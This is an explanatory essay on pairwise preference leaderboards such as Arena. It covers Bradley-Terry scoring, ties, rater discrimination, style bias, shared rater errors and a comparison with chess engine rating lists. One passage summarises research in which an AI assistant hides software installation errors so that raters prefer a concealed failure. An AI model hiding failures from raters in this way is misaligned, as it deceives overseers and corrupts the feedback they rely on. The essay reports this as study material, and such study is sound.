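# When pairwise preference rankings stop tracking capability as systems surpass their raters

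## Votes, scores and what a preference ranking is meant to measure

A preference ranking orders AI models by how often people choose one model's answers over another's. In each pairwise vote, a person called the rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the one they think is better. A statistical model turns many such votes into one score per AI model, and the scores make a leaderboard. The main alternative is the benchmark, usually a fixed set of questions with known answers. Votes can also cover open-ended work that has no answer key, such as drafting a letter, because the rater needs only an opinion. But a vote depends on what the rater notices, and the systems now outperform their raters on a growing number of tasks.

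### From one vote to a leaderboard

A much-cited example is Arena, a website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later went by LMArena. (In lower case, an arena is any public site where people vote between answers from two unnamed models.) According to Arena's *How It Works*, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes, and only then learns their names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site's founding paper, describes four possible verdicts: the first answer, the second answer, "tie" and "both are bad". A user who cannot decide may continue the conversation before voting. Only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

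Arena then filters the data for over-represented prompts, conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity, and users who seem to vote arbitrarily, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

Each vote that remains goes into a table of wins, which holds, for every pair of models, the share of votes each side took. The text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 covered 427 models, which make 90,951 possible pairs. Many of those pairs have never met, because Arena retires older models. To get from this patchy table to a single list, Arena uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor A a score R_A and assumes that

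P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The expected win rate depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 10 points gives an expected 51.4% of the wins, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. The scaling factor of 400 puts the scores in the range familiar from chess ratings. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call this rescaling purely cosmetic in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*.

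On 22 November, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of the runner-up. By the formula, the leader should win 51.0% of the votes between the two. The fifteenth model was 34 points behind the leader and should still win about 45% of the votes against it. Against Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model with 1,305 points, the leader should win 78%.

Arena chooses the scores that make the full record of votes most probable. With those scores, the number of wins the formula predicts for each model across all its battles equals the number it actually won. Arena weights both counts so that models with few battles are treated fairly. The scores also allow comparisons between models that never met. If A leads C by 100 points and C leads B by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat B 76% of the time.

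The fit can include factors other than which models are being compared. In May 2026, Arena added a term to account for voters' bias towards the left-hand answer in one type of battle. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard, uses the same method for style control, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting.

Scores are only relative. Adding 500 points to every model's score would leave every prediction unchanged, so one model's score has to be fixed as a reference. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Chatbot Arena fixed Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model, at 1,114. A score of 1,500 therefore doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability, and it can't be compared with the same score on another leaderboard. If every model in the pool improved by the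 same amount, as judged by voters, no score would change.

Each score also has a 95% confidence interval. In a second November snapshot, Arena scored its leader 1,526 ± 10 from 4,273 votes and an Anthropic model 1,503 ± 3 from 84,375. Arena uses these intervals to calculate a rank spread, the best and worst place a model could hold. The leader's spread ran from first to third because its interval went down to 1,516 and two rivals' intervals reached above that. Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears. More votes narrow the interval, but it covers only the chance variation in which votes came in, so a mistake that most voters share does not widen it.

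### Elo's running update, and ties

Until December 2023, Chatbot Arena published Elo scores, named after Arpad Elo, who devised the system for chess. Elo uses the same formula for the chance of winning but updates scores after each game. The winner gains K × (1 − P) points and the loser loses the same number, where P is the winner's predicted chance of winning and K sets the size of the update. If K is 20, beating an equal opponent earns 10 points, while beating one rated 400 points lower earns fewer than 2.

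Because the update runs in sequence, recent results weigh most, and the same results in a different order give different scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this both a benefit and a drawback, since the running score adapts when the competitors change but never settles. A fit to all the votes at once does settle on the true scores, if fixed true scores exist. That assumption suits language models better than chess players, because a released model mostly stays the same while a player improves and declines. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry scores because these are better for statistical estimation. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers there compared four ranking methods and found that the same votes could produce different results depending on the method.

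The Bradley-Terry formula does not account for ties. Huang and colleagues report that Arena counts a tie as one win and one loss, and counts a decisive vote (a vote for one of the two answers) twice so that the weights match. This brings scores closer together than leaving ties out would. Suppose that out of 100 votes A takes 40, B takes 20 and 40 are ties. Splitting the ties gives A 60% and a lead of 70 points, while leaving them out gives A two thirds of the votes and a lead of 120 points.

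The same thing happens on the real leaderboard. When Arena leaves ties out, the gap between first and tenth place grows from 29 points to 36, and the leader's vote count falls from 4,273 to 3,309, so nearly a quarter of its battles had no winner. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) models ties explicitly instead. That seems better if frequent ties are a sign that voters see little difference between the responses, because splitting or dropping ties hides how many there were.

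### The unit of the scale is the rater's noise

Researchers used pairwise judgments long before chatbots existed. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed a model of how people compare qualities without a measuring instrument, such as the heaviness of two objects or the strength of two opinions. In his model, each object produces an impression that varies from moment to moment around a typical value, and the rater picks whichever object makes the larger impression at the time. Raters therefore usually pick the heavier object, but they sometimes pick the lighter one when the two ranges of impressions overlap.

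If both impressions vary independently with the same standard deviation σ, the chance that the rater picks A is Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / (σ√2)), where μ is the typical impression and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This expression divides the gap between A and B by σ, so the unit of the scale is the rater's own noise. Bradley and Terry's model replaces Φ with a slightly different curve, but the same reasoning applies.

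If two models' answers differ by one σ for a group of raters, those raters pick the better answer 76% of the time, a gap of about 200 Elo points. Raters who are twice as noisy pick the better of the same answers 64% of the time, and the gap shrinks to about 99 points, although neither model has changed. A score gap therefore depends on both the models and the raters, including the raters' discrimination, which is how strongly their choices respond to a real difference.

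A small check by Chiang and colleagues fits this account. They had two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, rejudge 160 arena battles between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B. The experts checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. Arena users had preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time, while the experts preferred it 89.4% and 86.9% of the time. These rates correspond to Elo gaps of roughly 250 points for the users and 330 to 370 for the experts. Both experts also saw a larger gap than users did in a second pairing, with GPT-3.5-Turbo, though the sizes of these differences are uncertain with so few battles.

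### Preference and capability

A vote records which answer a person preferred. Capability is how well a system does a task by a standard that does not depend on what the rater notices, such as whether the code runs or the dose is right. Readers of leaderboards often want to know about capability, and researchers sometimes treat the scores as a measure of it. For example, Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026) build "capability profiles" from Bradley-Terry scores in *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering*, though they object to using a single score for all requests because different models are good at different things.

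Preference can stand in for capability when users want the task done well and can tell whether it was. They often can, for example when code crashes or a summary leaves out the one point they asked about. Raters don't have to be right every time. If the better answer wins only 55% of the votes and the errors are random, enough votes will still rank the two models correctly.

The founding paper offers some support. Across the two pairings, users agreed with the experts on 72% to 83% of battles, while the experts agreed with each other on 79% and 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. But GPT-4-Turbo was clearly stronger than both of its opponents, which made agreement easier.

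More recent evidence, however, shows that preference is a poor proxy for factual accuracy, which takes time and effort to check. For its July 2026 post *Factuality in the Arena*, Arena used search agents to check more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles. Models that voters preferred were only slightly more accurate, and Arena called the two signals "largely orthogonal". Most of the top models lost points as accuracy gained weight in the score. Accuracy of claims is a narrow measure, since a model can score perfectly by declining to say anything informative. The result therefore leaves open how well votes track other kinds of capability.

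### Three ways to surpass a rater

The claim that AI has surpassed its human raters can mean three things, and they have different consequences for a vote.

Surpassing a rater can mean doing the task better than the rater could. This alone does little harm to a preference ranking, because judging is often easier than doing. A person who could never write a good sonnet may still recognize one, and a beginner at chess can see which grandmaster gave checkmate. Votes can therefore rank systems that are much better at the task than the voters are.

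The rater may also be unable to check the result. Suppose a patient asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets two confident, opposite answers. The patient can easily tell the answers apart but can't know which is right, and so will judge by signs such as a named source, a clear explanation or a sure tone. The vote still reflects capability to the extent that those signs go with being correct. Arena justifies its factuality ranking partly by this problem, observing that models are increasingly better than humans at checking facts.

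Finally, it can mean that the rater cannot tell the two results apart. Two summaries of a contract may look equally complete to a tenant, although one omits a liability that a lawyer would spot at once. In Thurstone's terms, the two impressions have the same typical value, however large the real difference is. The chance of either choice is therefore 50%, and the formula gives a gap of zero. This is the only situation in which the vote directly stops carrying information about the difference.

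An even split can also mean that the answers are equally good. When Chiang and colleagues had a GPT-4 model judge GPT-4 against Llama-2-70b, GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on Python game programming and 53% on film recommendations. Recommending films was probably too easy to separate the two models, whoever judged. The votes alone don't show whether a task is too easy or the rater can no longer see differences between the answers.

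Once many voters can no longer tell the results apart, their votes may become close to random, and scores may bunch together whatever the real gaps in capability. The ranking may instead shift towards measuring style, because voters who see no difference in substance can still vote and may go by length, formatting or tone. Or it may keep tracking capability, if enough voters still see the difference or if better work continues to produce results that a weaker judge can recognise.

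## What happens to scores when raters stop seeing differences

All three outcomes follow from one extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which lets the raters' sensitivity to quality vary and adds a term for style:

P(A wins) = σ(γ(s_A − s_B) + β(x_A − x_B))

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) at 50%. The s terms are the true quality of each model's answers. The x terms are style, or features that can change a vote without changing how well the task was done. The factor γ is the raters' discrimination, and β is how strongly style affects their votes. With γ = 1 and β = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. One unit of t equals about 174 Elo points.

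If γ falls and style has no effect, every win rate moves towards 50% and the scores bunch together. If γ falls while β stays the same, style makes up a growing share of the sum, until the models are ranked by style alone. The order stays right as long as the quality term outweighs the style term. Suppose the weaker model's style is worth 35 points, enough to win 55% of the votes if quality were equal, and the stronger model's true quality lead is 100 points. The stronger model then leads by 65 points when γ = 1 and by 15 when γ = 0.5. The two models tie at γ = 0.35, and the weaker one ranks higher when γ is below that.

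Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, derives a formula of the same shape from an economic theory called rational inattention. People check an answer only as much as seems worth the effort, so an attention factor multiplies the quality difference's effect on the vote, while habits and first impressions are added without that scaling. This suggests why γ might fall as answers improve, since a subtle error in a fluent answer takes more work to find than incoherence does. The theory motivates the formula but doesn't fully prove it, and Xing treats the formula as a working assumption.

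### Closer models or less discerning raters

Leaving style aside, the votes depend only on the product γ(s_A − s_B). The stronger model wins 57.1% of the votes whether γ = 1 and the true gap is 50 points or γ = 0.5 and the true gap is 100 points, so we can't distinguish these two cases by collecting more votes.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, prove a version of this for several judges, each with a separate γ. Doubling every quality gap and halving every judge's discrimination leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The votes can show that one judge discriminates better than another, for example when one splits 70 to 30 on a pair where the other splits 55 to 45, but they can't show how well the panel discriminates overall. So if every judge's discrimination falls by the same proportion, the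 leaderboard looks just as it would if the models had converged.

Pairwise comparisons alone can't set the scale of the scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that multiplying all the scores and all the noise by the same number leaves every preference unchanged. Adding judgments of single answers against two fixed thresholds removes this ambiguity.

γ can be measured when an experimenter sets the true gap. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars lay closer to a target angle. The slopes linking the true difference to people's choices ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At the smallest difference, the least discerning participant would pick the right bar about 61% of the time and the most discerning about 94%. On a leaderboard, the same two bars would be 78 points apart if the least discerning participant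 judged them and 469 if the most discerning did. Participants also took longer over close pairs, so their response times gave information about the size of the gap that their choices did not.

Style makes identification even harder. Xing proves that if style effects can differ from pair to pair, then for any record of votes and any ranking, some set of style effects makes the two consistent. A larger dataset or a more flexible statistical model doesn't help, because the competing explanations fit equally well.

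An even split can have other causes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers anonymous votes with no tie option. A 50–50 result could mean that every rater chooses erratically, that half always prefer A and half always prefer B, or that nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random because they have to answer. Showing the same pair to the same rater twice reveals a lasting split, because raters with firm opinions repeat their choice, while those who are guessing contradict themselves half the time. Adding a tie option reveals when raters have no preference. But even both methods together can't distinguish models that are equally good from models whose differences raters can't see, since raters guess or declare a tie in both cases.

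### What one vote is worth

Fisher information measures how much a single observation tells about an unknown quantity. For the formula above, one vote carries

I = γ² p(1 − p)

units of information about the true quality gap, where p is the chance that A wins. The precision of the best possible estimate grows in proportion to I times the number of votes. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 1/4 when p is 50%, which is why arenas usually learn most from close matches. But γ² multiplies it. Halving the raters' discrimination means four times as many votes for the same precision, and cutting it to a tenth means a hundred times as many. At γ = 0 a vote is perfectly unpredictable and tells nothing about quality.

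A leaderboard fitted with the ordinary model can't account for γ². In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) estimate how precisely the votes determine a model's score by summing p(1 − p) over its battles. By that measure, even splits give the most certainty. If 5,000 raters guess and split evenly between two models, the estimated gap is 0 with a margin of about 10 points either way, even though the true gap could be 100.

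The number of votes needed to separate a win rate of 0.5 + ε from a coin flip follows from the usual 95% margin. Near an even split, the win rate measured from n votes has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Setting ε equal to 1.96 standard errors gives

n ≈ 0.96/ε²

A 100-point gap means a win rate of 64%, so ε is 0.14 and n is about 49. That is a minimum, because with 49 votes the measured win rate will fall below the significance threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the gap takes roughly twice as many votes. For small gaps, n ≈ 464,000/d², where d is the gap in Elo points. By this formula, detecting the 7-point lead at the top of Arena's list on 22 November would take about 9,500 head-to-head votes between the top two models, though the leaderboard also uses their results against other models.

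Better statistical methods can't remove the need for more votes when raters discriminate less. Xing derives a minimum number of votes that applies to any method of deciding which of two answers is better. To be wrong at most 5% of the time about a 100-point gap, a method needs at least 10 votes from raters with full discrimination and about 980 from raters with a tenth of it.

### Soft and hard ceilings

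Raters may still be able to tell a poor model from a decent one after they can no longer tell an excellent one from a slightly better one. A simple way to represent this is to set perceived quality to c(1 − e^(−q/c)), where q is true quality in points and c is the ceiling. Perceived quality rises almost as fast as true quality at first, then flattens and approaches c without reaching it. The table uses an illustrative ceiling of c = 200 and five models spaced 100 points apart. It also shows a hard ceiling, where perceived quality equals true quality up to 200 points and stays at 200 above that.

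| True quality of the two models | Gap under a soft ceiling | Stronger model's win rate | Votes needed | Gap under a hard ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 79 | 61.1% | 77 | 100 |
| 100 and 200 | 48 | 56.8% | 206 | 100 |
| 200 and 300 | 29 | 54.2% | 556 | 0 |
| 300 and 400 | 18 | 52.5% | 1,507 | 0 |

Under the soft ceiling, each gap is about 61% of the one before. The number of votes needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so each step needs about 2.7 times as many votes as the last. The models stay in the same order. Each model still has a single perceived quality, so the Bradley-Terry model fits these votes perfectly and a test of fit would not reveal a problem. Progress on the leaderboard would appear to slow down, although every step in capability was as large as the first.

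Scores reach a hard ceiling at complete rater saturation, when further gains in quality no longer change what raters choose. The models at 200, 300 and 400 points then all receive the same score, and more votes only make the tie look more certain. Task saturation, where the task is too easy to show differences between the systems, produces the same votes.

### When only some voters see the difference

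The pool of voters may include both specialists and people who lack the knowledge to judge the answers. Let the informed share, π, be the fraction of votes that come from raters who perceive the real difference. If everyone else picks at random, the stronger model's win rate is π times its win rate among informed raters, plus (1 − π)/2.

If the true gap is 100 points and the informed share is 10%, the stronger model wins 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 50% = 51.4% of the votes and appears to lead by about 10 points. Its margin over 50%, ε, is a tenth of its former size, so confirming the lead takes about 4,900 votes instead of 49. Even if every informed rater always picked the stronger model, it would win only 55% of the votes, so its apparent lead cannot exceed about 35 points, however large the true gap.

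One voter in ten is enough to put the models in the right order here because the other nine are neutral. If those nine instead prefer the weaker model's style by 55 to 45, the stronger model wins 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 45% = 46.9% of the votes. It appears to be 22 Elo points behind. After about 1,000 votes the wrong order looks statistically established, and more votes make it look more certain.

The break-even share is the point where the two groups cancel out. Write a for the informed raters' margin above 50% and b for the others' margin in favour of the weaker model. The votes tie when πa = (1 − π)b, which gives

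π = b/(a + b)

Here a is 14 percentage points and b is 5, so the informed share must exceed about 26%. The next table gives the break-even share for other cases.

| True gap | Others prefer the weaker model 51–49 | 55–45 | 60–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 22% | 58% | 74% |
| 100 points | 7% | 26% | 42% |
| 400 points | 2% | 11% | 20% |

The better model can still rank higher when most raters can't see the difference, but only if the gap is large. With a true gap of 25 points and a 55–45 lean toward the weaker model, most raters have to see the difference before the better model ranks higher. These figures assume that informed raters ignore style. If style sways them as much as it sways everyone else, the share of raters who must see the difference rises from 26% to 35% for the case in the middle of the table.

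### Independent errors and shared errors

The French mathematician Condorcet described the benign case in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. A group decides between two options by majority vote. Each member is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty, because many votes together reveal even a slight tendency towards the right option. If p is below one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as the group grows.

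The two mixed electorates above fall on opposite sides of that threshold. In one, each vote has a 51.4% chance of favouring the stronger model, so the majority picks it about 81% of the time with 1,001 votes and more than 99% of the time with 10,001. In the other, the chance is 46.9%, so the majority picks the stronger model about 2.5% of the time with 1,001 votes and almost never with 10,001.

Condorcet's theorem also requires votes to be independent, which a secret ballot doesn't guarantee. Two people who never speak can make the same mistake because they read the same misleading evidence or learned the same habits of judgment. The Encyclopedia describes how independence can conflict with the assumption that each person is usually right. Votes become independent only if the analysis holds all these common causes fixed, but under some of them, such as a convincing false witness, most people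 will be wrong.

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) assume that each juror tends to interpret the shared evidence as an ideal observer would, but that the evidence may be misleading. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If the evidence is misleading in a fifth of cases, even a jury of unlimited size is right only 80% of the time.

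This applies directly when many raters judge the same two answers. In an arena, each user usually brings a different request, so a misleading answer to one question affects few votes, and mistakes that depend on the question can average out across the leaderboard. But when raters share a preference for confident prose, they favor the same models from one question to the next. That error doesn't average out and can reverse a ranking.

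Panels of AI judges give an idea of how much errors can overlap. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges built on openly available models were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than five independent judges. Varying the judges' model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the best single judge did better than the panel of nine. Human voters may well be more varied than AI judges, so these numbers don't carry over to arenas.

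Raters also share an error when all of them see only part of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's choices between outputs. In the paper's formal model, a rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers the output with the higher expected value under that belief. Even with unlimited comparisons, the learned score is then the value the work appears to have.

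Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. If raters think that a log without errors might mean success, they prefer a hidden failure to a visible one, although both installations failed. When work looks better than it is, Lang and colleagues call the difference between its apparent and true value the overestimation error. They also show that correcting for the raters' beliefs isn't always enough, because even when those beliefs are known exactly, the choices sometimes fit several incompatible accounts of true value. A leaderboard fitted to the same kind of choices has the same problem, and collecting more votes would only measure appearances more precisely.

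### What the scores mean when the model is wrong

A mix of informed and guessing voters generally breaks the Bradley-Terry assumption that log odds add up along a chain of models. Suppose again that 10% of voters are informed and the rest guess, and that three models have true quality scores of 0, 400 and 800 points. Votes between neighbouring models give a gap of about 28.5 points per pair, so using only those votes, the top model scores 57 points above the bottom one. Direct votes between the top and bottom models give a gap of 34 points. The reported gap will fall between these figures, depending on which pairs the leaderboard runs.

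Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no set of scores reproduces the real win rates, fitting gives the scores whose predictions come closest, with each pair weighted by how often it was compared. In their simulations, the scores still converged as the data grew, but the errors in the predicted win rates stayed larger than when an exact fit was possible. They also found that choosing better pairings helped only when the gaps were large enough, because it couldn't make up for the weak signal from very small gaps.

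The fit can get the order wrong as well as the distances. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that fitting one set of scores to a mixed group of raters amounts to a Borda count, which ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others. Xing gives a three-way example in which the fit gets the order wrong even though the majority is right on every pair. A is truly better than B, and B better than C, by equal steps, but raters distinguish some pairs better than others. A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% and B beats C 88%. This could happen if A's answers were so advanced that raters could hardly judge them against anyone's. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, A averages 60% and B averages 64%, so the fit puts B at 192 points, A at 172 and C at 0. If C were removed from the leaderboard, the fit would put A 70 points ahead of B.

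A soft ceiling can't cause this reversal, because it gives each model a single perceived quality, and the reversal requires raters' ability to tell models apart to vary from pair to pair. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) shows that, with enough games, the fitted scores give the right order if a better competitor does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent and all pairs meet equally often. The first condition fails in Xing's example, where A does worse than B against C, but it holds for a mixture of informed and guessing raters. The paper also shows that uneven matchmaking can produce a wrong order even when the first condition holds, and real arenas don't match all pairs equally often.

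Arena votes depart slightly from the Bradley-Terry model. Tang and colleagues rejected the model on all eight datasets they tested, including chess, tennis and about 1.5 million Chatbot Arena battles. Elo scores still predicted the arena votes slightly better than a method that tracked a separate win rate for every pair. Xing analysed 15,001 decisive votes between 32 models, looking for log odds that don't sum to zero around a loop such as A–B–C–A. These inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The best single set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per vote, partly because of sampling noise. The excess inconsistency weakened when Xing counted ties as half wins, and differences between voters or prompts could explain it as well as limited attention could. Such inconsistencies therefore seem unlikely to reorder models whose scores are far apart.

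A good fit, however, is weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because the Bradley-Terry model can absorb some errors completely. Xing shows that if every ranked system has a fixed style advantage, the model can fit the votes exactly, with each score equal to γ times the system's true quality plus the value of its style, so no test of fit can detect the style component.

Confidence intervals don't reveal this kind of error either, because more votes only narrow them around the wrong estimate. In the earlier example with a 55–45 lean towards the weaker model's style, the stronger model was 100 points ahead but appeared 22 points behind. The 95% interval around that estimate runs from about −43 to 0 after 1,000 votes and from −24 to −19 after 100,000. More general formulas for the interval don't assume that the statistical model is correct, but they leave the estimate unchanged.

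Xu and colleagues observed the same effect in simulations where judges differed in discrimination but the fitted model treated them all alike. As the number of comparisons grew, the model's nominal 95% intervals contained the true scores less and less often. Coverage stayed close to 95% when the model allowed for the differences between judges.

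## Chess engine ratings, which need no rater

Chess programs, known as engines, overtook the best human players in the mid-2000s. No person is now strong enough to grade an engine's moves, but engine ratings don't require anyone to do so. Each game ends in checkmate or a draw under fixed rules, a program records the result, and the results go into much the same calculation that arenas apply to votes. In the model above, γ stays constant however strong the players become, and β is zero because style earns no points. Chess therefore shows how superhuman ability affects pairwise ratings when a rater's limits play no part.

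### How an engine list works

Volunteers run the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL). The blitz list that CCRL (2026) published on 16 May uses 1,961,809 games between 2,782 programs. Each engine gets two minutes per game plus one second per move, may not calculate during its opponent's turn, and starts from a general collection of openings up to 12 moves long. The testers own different computers, so they adjust the clock to match a reference processor, as Banks (2026) explains in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*. The program Bayeselo then fits the ratings to all the results at once.

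| Rank | Engine | Rating | Games drawn | Games played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 ± 10 | 74.8% | 3,086 |
| 2 | Torch v4 | 3785 ± 14 | 79.5% | 1,210 |
| 3 | Obsidian 16.0 | 3778 ± 13 | 80.2% | 1,679 |
| 4 | PlentyChess 6.0.2 | 3775 ± 13 | 82.0% | 1,716 |
| 5–6 | Reckless 0.9.0 | 3766 ± 13 | 89.9% | 1,590 |
| 10 | Caissa 1.22 | 3752 ± 12 | 83.6% | 1,976 |
| 50 | Booot 7.4 | 3656 ± 11 | 77.8% | 2,702 |
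| 100 | Cheng 4.48 | 3453 ± 10 | 60.5% | 3,199 |
| 200 | Wahoo 4.0.0 | 3084 ± 11 | 39.3% | 2,294 |

The ratings separate the engines well over the whole list. The usual formula predicts that Stockfish would score about 88% against the engine in 100th place and 98% against the one in 200th. The top engines are harder to separate. The first ten span only 40 points, and CCRL puts the chance that Stockfish is really stronger than Torch at 83.3%.

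### Why these numbers are not human ratings

A rating gap predicts results only between players whom a chain of games connects, and top engines now play almost entirely against other engines. An engine's rating of 3792 therefore cannot be reliably compared with the ratings of the best human players, which are a little above 2800. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which published an early list of engine ratings, tried to connect the two groups through games against people. It lowered its whole list several times to match human ratings, the last time by 100 points in 2000, according to a history that the engine tester John Kominek quotes in a forum thread begun by De Billoëz (2026), *Real engine ELO*.

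New matches against people would no longer help much in rating engines on the human scale. At a gap of 1,000 points, the Elo formula gives the human one draw in about 160 games, and at 1,200 points, one in about 500. Telling these two gaps apart would take thousands of games, and the human would lose nearly all of them. Stockfish's developers call rating it on a human scale almost impossible, because a person would have to keep playing until they had at least a handful of draws and wins. Stefan Pohl, a German tester, labels his ratings "Celo", for computer Elo, so that readers don't confuse them with human ratings.

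Two engine lists can be just as disconnected from each other. In December 2025, Stockfish 17.1 had 4081 points on CCRL's list for Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, and 3845 on its list for Chess324, which uses a smaller set of starting positions (Banks, *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)*). The difference doesn't mean that the engine plays Chess960 better.

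Ratings can even rank engines in the wrong order when too few games connect them. Kominek describes an experiment in which several engines played each other with small search budgets (limits on how many positions they could examine per move). With larger budgets, each version of Stockfish played only copies of itself. Stockfish 10 was rated higher than Stockfish 11, but when the two later played each other at the largest budget, Stockfish 11 won 123 games, lost 50 and drew 475.

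### Draws shrink the gaps

The share of draws in the CCRL blitz table rises with strength, from 39% for the engine in 200th place to between 75% and 90% for the leaders. Leading engines also draw more often than they used to. In a forum thread titled *CCRL draw percentage?*, clumma counted draws in 49% of the games of Komodo 8, a leading engine of 2014, and 57% of those of Stockfish 6, from 2015. Those games came from a CCRL list that gives engines far more time than the blitz table does, and slower games usually produce more draws, as the Chessprogramming wiki notes.

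In *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?*, a thread begun by Barua (2024), Banks explains that the top engines search so deeply that they have trouble beating each other, and that CCRL starts them from balanced openings. Stockfish's developers report that the draw rate between engines of similar strength approaches 100% from such openings, especially in longer games on powerful hardware.

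Like a tie in an arena, a draw pulls both scores towards 50%. Suppose that one engine always wins three games for every one it loses, and only the draw rate changes:

| Draw rate | Wins, draws and losses in 200 games | Score | Elo gap | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150, 0, 50 | 75% | 191 | 12 |
| 50% | 75, 100, 25 | 62.5% | 89 | 27 |
| 80% | 30, 160, 10 | 55% | 35 | 73 |
| 90% | 15, 180, 5 | 52.5% | 17 | 150 |
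| 98% | 3, 196, 1 | 50.5% | 3 | 765 |

The last column uses the same 95% margin as the vote counts in the previous section. The gap falls from 191 points to 3 even though the ratio of wins to losses stays the same. The number of games rises steeply, but only about 12 to 15 of them are decisive in each case. Draws make the evidence slower to collect, but they don't make each win less informative.

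The rating gap also has a ceiling if the weaker engine can always hold a draw in some share of games. With guaranteed draws in 90% of games, even a perfect opponent scores at most 55%, which is a lead of 35 points. Kominek, describing a three-year-old experiment of his from memory, reported signs of such a ceiling. As their search budgets doubled, Stockfish 10 and 11 kept gaining and passed 4,000 points, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around 3,600. He traced the difference to a set of openings from which the newer versions could always draw.

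### More time, smaller gaps

De Billoëz started the thread because Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3,800 on CCRL's blitz list but about 3,600 on its slower one, where engines get 15 minutes for 40 moves. He concluded that at least one list had to be wrong. Kominek replied that both could be right, since each describes results within its own pool. Engines make fewer mistakes when they have more time, so stronger engines have less to exploit and the ratings move closer together. If two lists give some weak engine the same fixed rating, this effect alone will put the best engine lower on the slow list, even though it plays better with more time.

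Progress between versions can look smaller for the same reason. The Stockfish project reports that version 19 gained up to 44 points on version 18. Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing*, gives each engine 30 minutes plus five seconds per move, and his list of 13 November puts the two versions 30 points apart. Openings and hardware may account for some of the difference between the two results.

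### Starting one side near a win

The most direct remedy is to start games from unbalanced openings. Stockfish's evaluations now have a fixed scale, on which +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent and 0.0 means an almost certain draw. A small mistake by either side can therefore decide whether a game that starts near +1.0 is won or drawn.

Pohl compiles openings of this kind, which favour White. For his *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist* (January 2026), 16 engines played 120,000 games at three minutes plus one second per move. White won 49.7%, Black won 0.8%, and 49.5% were drawn. In the November list's 30-minute games, Black won 39 of 27,000 and 63.4% were drawn, so extra time still produces draws from difficult positions.

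With such openings, the side an engine gets matters more than how well it plays. Testers therefore play each opening twice, with colours reversed. Pohl also rescored his January games so that each pair counted as a single win, draw or loss. The next table shows how far the same versions of three engines trailed Stockfish 17.1 on the two lists.

| Engine | CCRL blitz | Pohl, single games | Pohl, game pairs |
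|---|---|---|---|
| Berserk (June 2025) | 26 points | 117 | 290 |
| KomodoDragon 3.3 | 29 points | 166 | 393 |
| Stormphrax 7.0 | 43 points | 187 | 451 |

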